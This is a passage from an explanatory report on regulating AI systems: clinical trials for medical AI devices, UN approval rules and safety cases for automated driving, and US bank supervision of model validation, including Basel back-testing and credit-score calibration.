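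The link between missing validation and recalls is a warning sign, but it does not prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made little more than half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. Their products may be more widely used, which gives customers more chances to find faults. A company with a large quality department may also recall a product for a fault that a smaller firm would overlook. A prospective trial would do little to prevent a bug introduced by a later software update.

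Trials that measure what happens to patients are rarer still. The largest for AI in breast screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and false alarms were no more common in the AI group.

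Finding more cancers at screening is not clearly a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. If AI finds dangerous tumours sooner, there should be fewer interval cancers. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it succeeded. Interim results had also shown that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These results make a good case for using the tested system in a similar screening programme, though they do not show that it saves lives. They provide little evidence about other mammography software, which may find different cancers.

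### Comparison data or a new trial

One argument for faster clearance is that many patients now go without a test. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations on the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, and more than 24,000 people a year lose vision to the disease. In earlier studies that used the same severity scale, eye specialists had a sensitivity of between 33% and 73%. Software with 80% sensitivity could therefore prevent a good deal of blindness, and some of that benefit would be lost if clearance took a year longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly warns that poorly calibrated rules for generative AI could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

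A maker can also produce comparison data in days by running a new model and its predicate on the same stored images. Those images can include many more examples of a rare condition than a clinic would see in a year. Because both products analyse the same patients, differences in case difficulty cannot distort the comparison.

Supporters of prospective trials reply that stored images leave out much of what goes wrong in a clinic. In its trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity ten percentage points lower than its laboratory version, probably in part because newly trained staff took the photographs. Stored images would not have revealed that problem, whether they were used to test one product or to compare two.

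They can also question how much time faster clearance would save. The IDx-DR trial recruited 900 people in about seven months, and the FDA made its decision three months after the company applied. Earlier clearance also does not guarantee that patients benefit. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the first two autonomous retinal systems account for less than 0.1% of US screenings, even though the FDA authorised them years ago and insurers pay for their use. The researchers have an interest in describing competitors' products as failures, but if the figure is roughly right, the main obstacles to adoption were cost, equipment and clinic routines.

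The makers' best argument against requiring prospective trials is that diabetic retinopathy is unusually easy to study. About a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had it, and experts could establish the correct diagnosis on the same day. If a disease affects one person in 200, a trial needs tens of thousands of people to find enough cases. Requiring a prospective trial for such a disease could mean that nobody develops the software. A well-planned study of stored images from several hospitals would then be much better than nothing, provided that the maker fixed its analysis in advance and included the poor-quality images.

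Another objection to comparison data is that small losses can accumulate. If the FDA accepted each new product with a sensitivity up to two points below that of its predicate, a chain of five clearances could lower sensitivity from 87% to 77% without any single step looking serious. Special controls reduce this danger only partly, because those for retinal software set no minimum sensitivity. The AEYE-DS results show no such decline, but a few products from three companies provide little evidence. A fixed minimum for each device type would remove the problem, and the FDA could set one without requiring a new trial for every product.

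The history of the retinal devices suggests that a new trial is worth its cost when the camera, the users or the patients change, because stored images cannot show how the new combination will work. When only the software changes and the images stay the same, a comparison on stored images can largely show how well the new version works, and the FDA can approve a plan for some of these changes in advance. Outcome trials on the Swedish scale are too expensive to run for every product. They are most valuable where finding more disease might not help patients, as in cancer screening, and before a health system replaces one of the two human readers with software.

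## Approving automated driving systems

A trial with 900 patients can show roughly how often retinal software makes mistakes, but estimating how often an automated driving system (ADS) has fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of road tests before the first sale. Under the UN's new rules, a manufacturer therefore argues in writing that its ADS is safe, and a government authority checks the argument and the tests behind it. American law favours fixed tests that any laboratory can repeat, but the federal regulator began work on such tests for automated driving only in March 2026.

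### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which share a technical core. Both apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including systems that ask a person to take over at the limits of that domain. Driver aids such as adaptive cruise control remain under other rules.

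The forum needed two texts because its members work under two agreements. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer with a German approval could then sell the same type of vehicle in Japan without a second assessment of its driving system.

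The GTR is a template for national rules under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and notify the forum in writing if it finds that it cannot. China's representative told a UN working party in January that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

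Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. The GTR had no such waiting period, but manufacturers have no duties under it until a country writes it into national law.

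Mutual recognition is more ambitious for automated driving than for headlamps, because traffic rules and driving habits differ between countries. In its feedback on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car will obey another country's traffic rules, and that assessors should also check this on that country's roads. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation No. 185 would cover authorities that receive an approval from abroad. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UK's representative replied that they cover only the authority that grants the approval. A country may therefore depend entirely on another country's judgement of the cars driven on its roads.

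The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These rules came with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift that limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The limit still applies to driverless taxis.

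### What the authority examines

The assessment starts with the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system from development until the vehicles leave service. This system sets out the procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling hazards. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft GTR called for regular audits by both the manufacturer and independent outsiders. An auditor could take one known fault, such as cars entering closed work zones, and trace who received the reports, who judged the risk, and whether anyone checked that the repair worked.

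Manufacturers worry about having to repeat these audits. In September 2026 their international association, OICA, and two other industry associations objected to a proposal that a single authority issue both the certificates for a company's management systems and the approval of the vehicle. They said the proposal would lead to two or three approvals of the same management system, according to the summary at GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks UN vehicle rules.

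The authority then decides how far to trust the manufacturer's simulator. A simulator can run dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results are only as good as its models of tyres, sensors and other road users. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has written technical guidance for this credibility check. The basic method is to run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road and stops in 33 metres. If the simulator assumes 8 m/s², the simulated car stops in 25 metres and avoids a pedestrian 30 metres away whom the real car would hit.

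A simulator can also be adequate for testing some claims but not others. Liu and colleagues' simulated laps did not test the car's sensors, so they can support claims about its decisions in traffic, but not about whether its cameras would have detected that traffic.

Track and road tests cover some of what simulation misses. On a track, an assessor can send a dummy across the car's path ten times at the same speed and see whether the car reacts the same way each time. Public roads present situations that test designers did not anticipate, but dangerous ones are rare. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that none of these methods is sufficient on its own under the regulation.

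The manufacturer brings all this together in a safety case, which consists of claims about what the system does safely, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk in one city at up to 50 km/h, by day or night and in any rain. A narrower claim under it might be that the taxi stops for pedestrians who cross in front of it. The argument is that the taxi detects them from far enough away to stop, and the evidence is measured detection and braking distances.

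An assessor can check that argument with simple arithmetic. If the taxi takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Suppose the tests show reliable detection at 40 metres in dry weather but only 20 metres in heavy rain at night. The claim then fails for heavy rain at night, even if every measurement is correct. The manufacturer would have to improve the sensors, lower the speed in those conditions, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

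Finally, the authority can demand demonstrations or further audits, or run its own tests. It cannot repeat thousands of simulations, so it has to choose a few confirmatory tests. The most informative are those that target the points where the manufacturer's safety argument looks weakest. A failure in one of these tests matters more than one failure among thousands of tests during development, because the manufacturer had claimed it would not happen. Once the vehicles are on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and report safety problems.

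The regulations give the assessor few fixed criteria for these judgements. The draft GTR requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system respond to relevant objects and events, but Sidley found no objective, numerical performance requirements in it. A UK paper dated 30 September 2026 lists places in the adopted texts where a requirement has no matching assessment provision, or the reverse. A new UN working group holds its first meeting on 7 December and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

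Authorities will also have to wait for official guidance on interpreting the rules. The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 should take effect about two months earlier. The guidance may still settle less than assessors would like. One drafting proposal, listed as UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make clear that its examples are optional and that authorities must assess each safety case on its own merits.

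### A competent and careful human driver

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In the draft guidance, this driver is a general concept that fits any technology. Under an amendment to the draft, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others.

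The choice of approach can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). One approach compares the system with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a person. If the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 metres per second. With a system that reacts in 0.9 seconds and brakes equally hard, the car hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second, so the system passes because it has done better than the reference driver.

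Another approach is to ask how a careful person would drive on such a street. Many would slow down beside parked cars because someone might step out. At 7 metres per second, the same model driver, with its one-second reaction time, stops after 10.5 metres and hits nobody. By this measure the system fails because it was going too fast before the pedestrian appeared.

A manufacturer can also compare its vehicles' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same area. This avoids guessing what a careful person would do, but it requires the very long driving distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated, so it is of little use before launch. The human figures also need to come from similar driving conditions, because crash rates on rural motorways are a poor guide to a taxi service in a city centre.

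There is therefore a fairly good reason to leave the choice of comparison open, because a reference driver suits sudden emergencies, a description of careful behaviour suits ordinary driving, and crash rates suit a large fleet already on the road. But two manufacturers could choose different comparisons and both receive approvals valid in dozens of countries. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical human driver is a reasonable starting point but not enough without objective criteria that manufacturers can use to certify compliance and the agency can use to check it.

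A report by the Scottish Law Commission discusses three possible standards for how safe an automated driving system must be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people consulted thought all three were too low. The last is the easiest to measure, but the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system could beat it and still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person.

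### The fixed rule for lane keeping

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, provides an example of a numerical criterion. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads until they signal the driver to take over. Its general requirement is as open as those in the new regulations. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database. But for some situations, the regulation also defines which collisions count as preventable.

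One of these is the cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The lane-keeping system must avoid a collision if:

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed, meaning how much faster the automated car is travelling than the other vehicle. The time to collision is the gap between them divided by v. The rule applies if the other vehicle holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

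The formula follows from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing that distance by v gives v/(2 × 6), the shortest time to collision at which a car that brakes at once can avoid contact. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the distance the car covers before its brakes take hold.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must therefore avoid a car that cuts in 13 metres ahead, but the formula does not require it to avoid one that cuts in 11 metres ahead. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the limit rises to 2.02 seconds and the gap to about 40 metres.

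Laboratories in Japan and Germany could run this test with the same speeds and gap and should reach the same verdict, without having to agree on what a careful driver is. But the criterion covers only one manoeuvre on one kind of road, and a system could meet it by repeatedly braking hard at the last moment when an attentive driver would have seen the other car drifting and slowed down early. ETSC made a related complaint about draft rules that required a system to anticipate danger but did not explicitly include anticipation among the things to assess. A driverless taxi would also need criteria for junctions, cyclists, ambulances, roadworks and much else.

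### Scenarios and coverage

Scenario-based assessment extends this kind of test to many situations. A scenario describes a type of event, such as a cut-in, but leaves open quantities such as the speeds, the gap, the weather and the light. Testers create individual tests by choosing values for those quantities. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five quantities takes 100,000 tests, which is one reason manufacturers need simulators.

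The scenarios also have to cover the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer says the system can drive. The assessor looks for scenarios that test each condition, including combinations such as a cyclist at dusk on a wet road. Under the UN rules, authorities audit the manufacturer's own analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Such wording is open to argument. A 2021 draft of the EU rules, quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), required a system to manage "all normal driving situations reasonably expected" in its domain, and nobody can list all of those. If the manufacturer overlooks a hazard when it describes the domain, it will probably leave it out of its scenarios too.

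Coverage is much easier to establish in a car park, where the EU now prescribes standard scenarios for automated valet parking. In one scenario, the car must detect a small obstacle in its path. The manufacturer first declares the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. It also declares the distance at which the car reacts and the car's top speed, which may not exceed 30 km/h.

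The tester then starts the car and places the object in its path at each of eight locations that exist in the intended car park:

- in the middle of the path, at least one vehicle length from the parking space
- in the middle of the path, behind a curve
- near the top of a downward ramp
- on the flat just after a downward ramp
- in the centre of a parking space
- near the bottom of an upward ramp
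- on the flat just after an upward ramp
- behind a curve on a ramp

Each time, the car must detect the object, stop before reaching it, and drive on once the tester has removed it. Curves and ramps make this harder by hiding the object or moving it out of a sensor's field of view. At 30 km/h, a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs almost nine metres to stop, so it must detect the object from at least that far away or approach the bend more slowly.

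This test is more specific than anything reported from the UN regulations, but it still leaves much to judgement. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add conditions and scenarios, so two authorities may run somewhat different tests. The manufacturer also has an incentive to declare a larger object. A test with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old would not show whether the system can detect a crawling child. The rules reduce this risk by separately requiring the car to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its direction of travel, and an authority could use that requirement to insist on a smaller dummy.

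In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission proposed common safety performance indicators to measure risky driving on open roads. These count crashes as well as warning signs such as near misses. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, researchers tested the indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale (AUROC) as the sepsis studies. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

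These results are promising for monitoring, but they do not yet provide a test of whether a system drives safely. A very short gap is part of a rear-end crash, so an indicator can detect such crashes without predicting which of two fleets will have more. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study of ordinary American drivers. An automated car that reacts faster than a person may be able to follow more closely at the same risk, so an authority would need to know how these measures relate to crashes in automated fleets before it could set a limit. The method of Liu and colleagues is closer to a pass/fail test because it estimates a crash rate.

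### The American position

The United States voted for the GTR, but in Sidley's view it will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its own regulations. By law, federal safety standards must be stated in objective terms, and a duty to drive like a careful person does not obviously qualify. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting to write performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published at the end of July, gives no date for a proposal.

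Most of the agency's other recent proposals remove regulatory obstacles instead of testing how a car drives. For vehicles without manual controls, it wants to drop the requirements for a gear display and for clearing the windscreen, since no one on board needs to check the gear or watch the road. It has also proposed adapting the brake standard. These changes make sense, but a car that runs red lights could still meet all of the revised standards.

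Exemptions give NHTSA more control. A company can apply for an exemption to sell or operate vehicles that do not meet every standard, for instance because they have no steering wheel. Any conditions NHTSA set used to be fixed for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has been able to attach an operational authorisation, which could first allow a small, low-speed service and then broader use as the system improves. This resembles an approval of the driving system for a particular domain. However, a company can avoid the process by fitting its system to an ordinary car that already meets the standards.

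The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and has invited comments until 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, driving skills and work zones, among other subjects.

Congress may go further and require manufacturers to have safety cases, under a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released in January 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, and its safety standard would be very different from earlier ones. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws on these vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. An industry group that represents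 Waymo and other companies supported the bill, while unions resisted it.

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. The bill had bipartisan origins, but every Democrat voted against it, objecting that it would override state safety powers too early, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) reported on 17 June that the full committee had since passed some of its vehicle safety measures for a larger transport bill but included no major provisions on automated vehicles. The law firm still described the SELF DRIVE Act as the leading bill on the subject. Another House committee had put similar provisions for commercial vehicles, such as lorries, into its own part of the transport bill.

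Overriding state law would have the largest effect in states such as California, where the DMV reads a company's safety case before issuing a permit. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the draft bill's safety case requirements "problematic" at a House hearing because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation. If Congress passed such a bill and it displaced California's permit, companies would still have to write safety cases, but officials might not read them until something went wrong.

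### Safety cases or pass/fail tests

Supporters of safety cases point out that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a technology that is still changing. A fixed test written in 2021, for example, might have assumed high-definition maps that some newer systems hardly need. A safety case can address the particular sensors, streets and weather of one service, and an assessor can investigate any weakness in the argument. Safety cases also work under different legal systems. OICA welcomed the UN texts partly because they connect countries that approve vehicles with countries where manufacturers certify their own, though it wanted further harmonisation of the rules on using automated vehicles.

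Those newer systems also make safety cases harder to build. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions. The argument about the driverless taxi had separate steps, detecting a pedestrian and then braking, but an end-to-end model may have no separate detection step to measure. Japan told the UN working group in October that such systems make it hard to see how decisions arise, to reproduce behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It proposed discussing whether they need their own requirements. For now, an assessor has to rely more on how the whole car behaves in tests.

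Consumer Reports accepts safety cases but worries about who will check them. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, it warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which only the company decides whether its system is safe enough. It asked for independent assessment, by the agency or by outside experts, and said that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting federal standards. This objection is serious for the American bill but weaker for Regulation No. 185, which requires an authority to review the case before approval. Even careful authorities, however, might disagree about how much evidence is enough.

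Pass/fail tests make such differences visible. If two cars face the same cut-in, anyone can see which of them stopped, and a regulator can repeat the test after a complaint. Such tests also appeal to the public. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. An opinion survey cannot show whether cars that pass such a test are less likely to crash.

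The usual objection to standardised tests is that companies will design their products to pass them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and behaved differently on the road. A milder version of this problem can arise without cheating. If the only cut-in test uses a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 13 metres, engineers will spend their time on that case.

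Regulators can reduce this problem without making the test subjective. They could publish the formula and the range of closing speeds, say from 5 to 20 metres per second, and draw the values at random on the day of the test. The manufacturer could still check the entire range beforehand, as expected under American law, but could not prepare only for the values tested. Random values do not help with situations that the test designers never considered, so the manufacturer would still need a safety case for the rest of the operational design domain.

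Combining minimum tests with a reviewed safety case therefore looks better than using either alone. The tests would limit how lenient an assessor could be, and the safety case would cover hazards that have no test yet. The EU's rules for automated parking work roughly this way, listing test scenarios and letting an authority add more. For open roads, regulators could start by testing for failures that fleets have already shown. A closed lane marked with cones is easy to set up on a track, and Waymo's repeated incursions in 2026 would give an authority good reason to make it a compulsory test.

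## Validating AI models in banks and insurers

US bank supervisors examine the bank and expect it to show that it controls the models it uses, because a credit score that works well at one bank can fail at another. By contrast, a lane closed with cones poses much the same problem to every driverless car.

### Why supervisors examine the firm

A medical regulator reviews a device mainly when its maker applies to sell it. Bank examiners have a continuing right to inspect a bank's records and question its staff, so they can ask how a model has performed since their last visit. Unlike medical regulators, they are mainly concerned with whether the bank will lose money, which depends on both the model's accuracy and how much lending relies on it.

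Certifying the model would also fail to catch misuse. A score built on credit card customers may rank them very well and still be a poor guide to who will repay a 30-year mortgage. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how far different investments would fall together, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The Federal Reserve and the OCC responded in April 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which was the standard for American banks for 15 years, until SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026.

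### What SR 26-2 asks of a bank

SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The new definition covers only "complex" methods and excludes rule-based software that doesn't use such theory. A rule that rejects every applicant with a bankruptcy in the past two years is therefore not a model, although it might reject more applicants than a credit score does.

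A bank then decides how material each model is, based on its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and its purpose. A model used to decide who gets $5 billion of mortgages is material on both counts, while one that forecasts branch visits probably isn't. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether its use grows. The bank separately considers each model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data.

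Validation has three parts. One is the review of conceptual soundness, in which validators check whether the model's design makes sense. For example, a model might treat high earners as worse risks than people on middle incomes. A validator might find that most high earners in the development data came through one careless broker, so the model has learned the effect of that broker rather than of high income. When a machine-learning model has no theory to examine, the agencies suggest measuring how it uses its inputs or comparing it with other models.

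Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If the errors exceed the bank's thresholds, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as customers and markets change.

Banks normally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use it sooner if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually.

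The agencies kept effective challenge, the central idea of SR 11-7. It means critical analysis by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing to get them fixed. For example, a validator lacks independence if their manager earns a bonus for loan volume, and lacks standing if nobody has to respond to their reports.

SR 26-2 adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is fair to small banks that cannot afford a separate department. But rigour is harder to check than an organisation chart, because the examiner needs enough expertise to have done the review themselves.

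Models bought from a vendor are harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The bank should still learn how the model works, what data it was built on and how it performs, and compare the model's estimates with the bank's own results. The bank can hire outsiders to do this but remains responsible for overseeing them.

### How much force the guidance has

SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. SR 26-2 states that it does not have the force of law, but supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

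The second of those grounds became narrower in November 2026. Under a rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, a practice is unsafe or unsound if it departs from prudent operation and is likely to materially harm the bank's finances, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The rule also sets uniform standards for the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The OCC's official release (2026) puts financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026).

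An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit score may therefore have trouble acting on that alone. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses the score for $200 million of personal loans, and the score is so bad that losses double from 2% to 4%. The extra loss is $4 million, which hardly threatens the bank.

Davis Polk quotes the agencies' aim of reducing "unnecessary burden", and some of the old paperwork probably did little for safety. The objection is that loans often take a year or more to go bad, so a missing validation can be visible long before the losses are. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the higher bar for criticism, warning that it could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

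SR 26-2 applies to conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI and agents. In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", and in May it was still only a plan, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). It does not appear in OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 23 October. (The regulators had put similar questions to the industry in March 2021.)

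The OCC's next bulletin, on 4 November, announced a framework for its own examiners instead. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), named after the government's new term for AI, advises examiners to classify systems by the consequences of failure and the power given to them, not by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. These criteria are a better starting point than the word "complex" in SR 26-2, which would exclude the simple agent. But the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

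### The Basel back-test

Regulators have used a common numerical test for one kind of model since the 1990s. With their supervisor's permission, large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The traditional measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has banks check this forecast by counting exceptions, the days in the past 250 on which the loss was larger.

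A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If days are independent, the chance of five or more is:

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), summed over k = 0 to 4

This comes to 10.8%, so about one correct model in nine would leave the green zone in a given year. The table compares a correct model with a faulty one whose forecast fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should.

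| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance with a correct model | Chance with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

The faulty model has a 44% chance of looking fine. A year of data is too short to distinguish it reliably from an accurate one, so the committee made the consequences gradual. Under the original rules, a bank multiplies its average value at risk by the number in the table. If that average is $10 million, the bank needs $30 million of capital in the green zone and $36.5 million after seven exceptions. In the red zone it needs $40 million, and the supervisor presumes the model is wrong. In the yellow zone the bank can try to show that bad luck caused the exceptions.

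The American market-risk rule has used the same multipliers. On 19 March 2026, US regulators proposed new capital rules for the largest banks and those with large trading businesses, and the OCC's list of bulletins to 23 October includes no final version. The newer Basel standard bases capital on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so it reflects how large the worst losses are. It keeps the count of exceptions as a check, with a smaller multiplier, and adds a test for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, loses permission to use the model.

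Counting exceptions ignores the size of the losses. If the forecast is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $200 million each count as one exception. Exceptions also cluster in crises, so the calculation above, which treats days as independent, understates how often a correct model would have a year with many exceptions. Still, two supervisors with the same records will reach the same count. The test is possible because a trading model's forecast can be checked every working day, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a mistake.

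### Validating a credit score

A validator usually begins by testing a model's discrimination, which in statistics means how well it separates good loans from bad. For example, a model might assign risks of 30% and 12% to two borrowers who later default, and 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% to eight who repay. There are 16 ways to pair a defaulter with someone who repaid, and the defaulter has the higher risk in 15 of them. The AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. Banks often convert this to a Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUROC minus one, here 0.88.

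Good ranking does not make the percentages right. If the model halved every risk, the order would stay the same and so would the AUROC, but the bank would expect half as many defaults. Calibration checks for this by comparing predicted and actual defaults, preferably in several bands of risk. Here is an invented result for 1,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
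|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1%) | 600 | 6 | 7 |
| Middle (5%) | 300 | 15 | 24 |
| High (19%) | 100 | 19 | 29 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |

If loans defaulted independently, the total would usually fall within about 12 of the predicted 40, so 60 defaults are very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the error is in the middle and high bands. If each default costs $5,000, the bank has underestimated its losses by $100,000 and probably charged risky borrowers too little. However, a factory closure could cause many defaults at once and produce the same table, even if the model was reasonable when the bank built it. Before ordering a rebuild, the validator has to find out whether the model was flawed or an event like this caused the extra defaults.

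The validator also checks whether the model is stable. Randomly splitting one set of loans into development and test data is a weak check, because both parts reflect the same economic conditions. An out-of-time test is harder to pass, because the bank builds the model on loans from, say, 2021 to 2023 and tests it on loans from 2024.

### Explaining a refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons if asked, and usually sends them with the refusal. A traditional scorecard makes the reasons easy to identify because it adds up points. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 620. Compared with a typical approved customer, she lost 45 points for using most of her credit limit, 30 for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. The lender lists the reasons in that order.

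A machine-learning model may not assign fixed points to each input, because the effect of a missed payment, for example, can depend on a hundred other inputs. Lenders then use a second method to divide the score among the inputs, and the result depends on which customers the applicant is compared with. The missed payment might be the applicant's main problem when compared with people who barely passed, but not when compared with another group.

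A validator can test the stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. If lowering the applicant's credit use to the typical level raised her score to 625, that would confirm that her credit use was enough to refuse her. If her score barely changed, the stated reason would be wrong, and she might spend months paying down a card with little effect on her score.

### Unequal treatment

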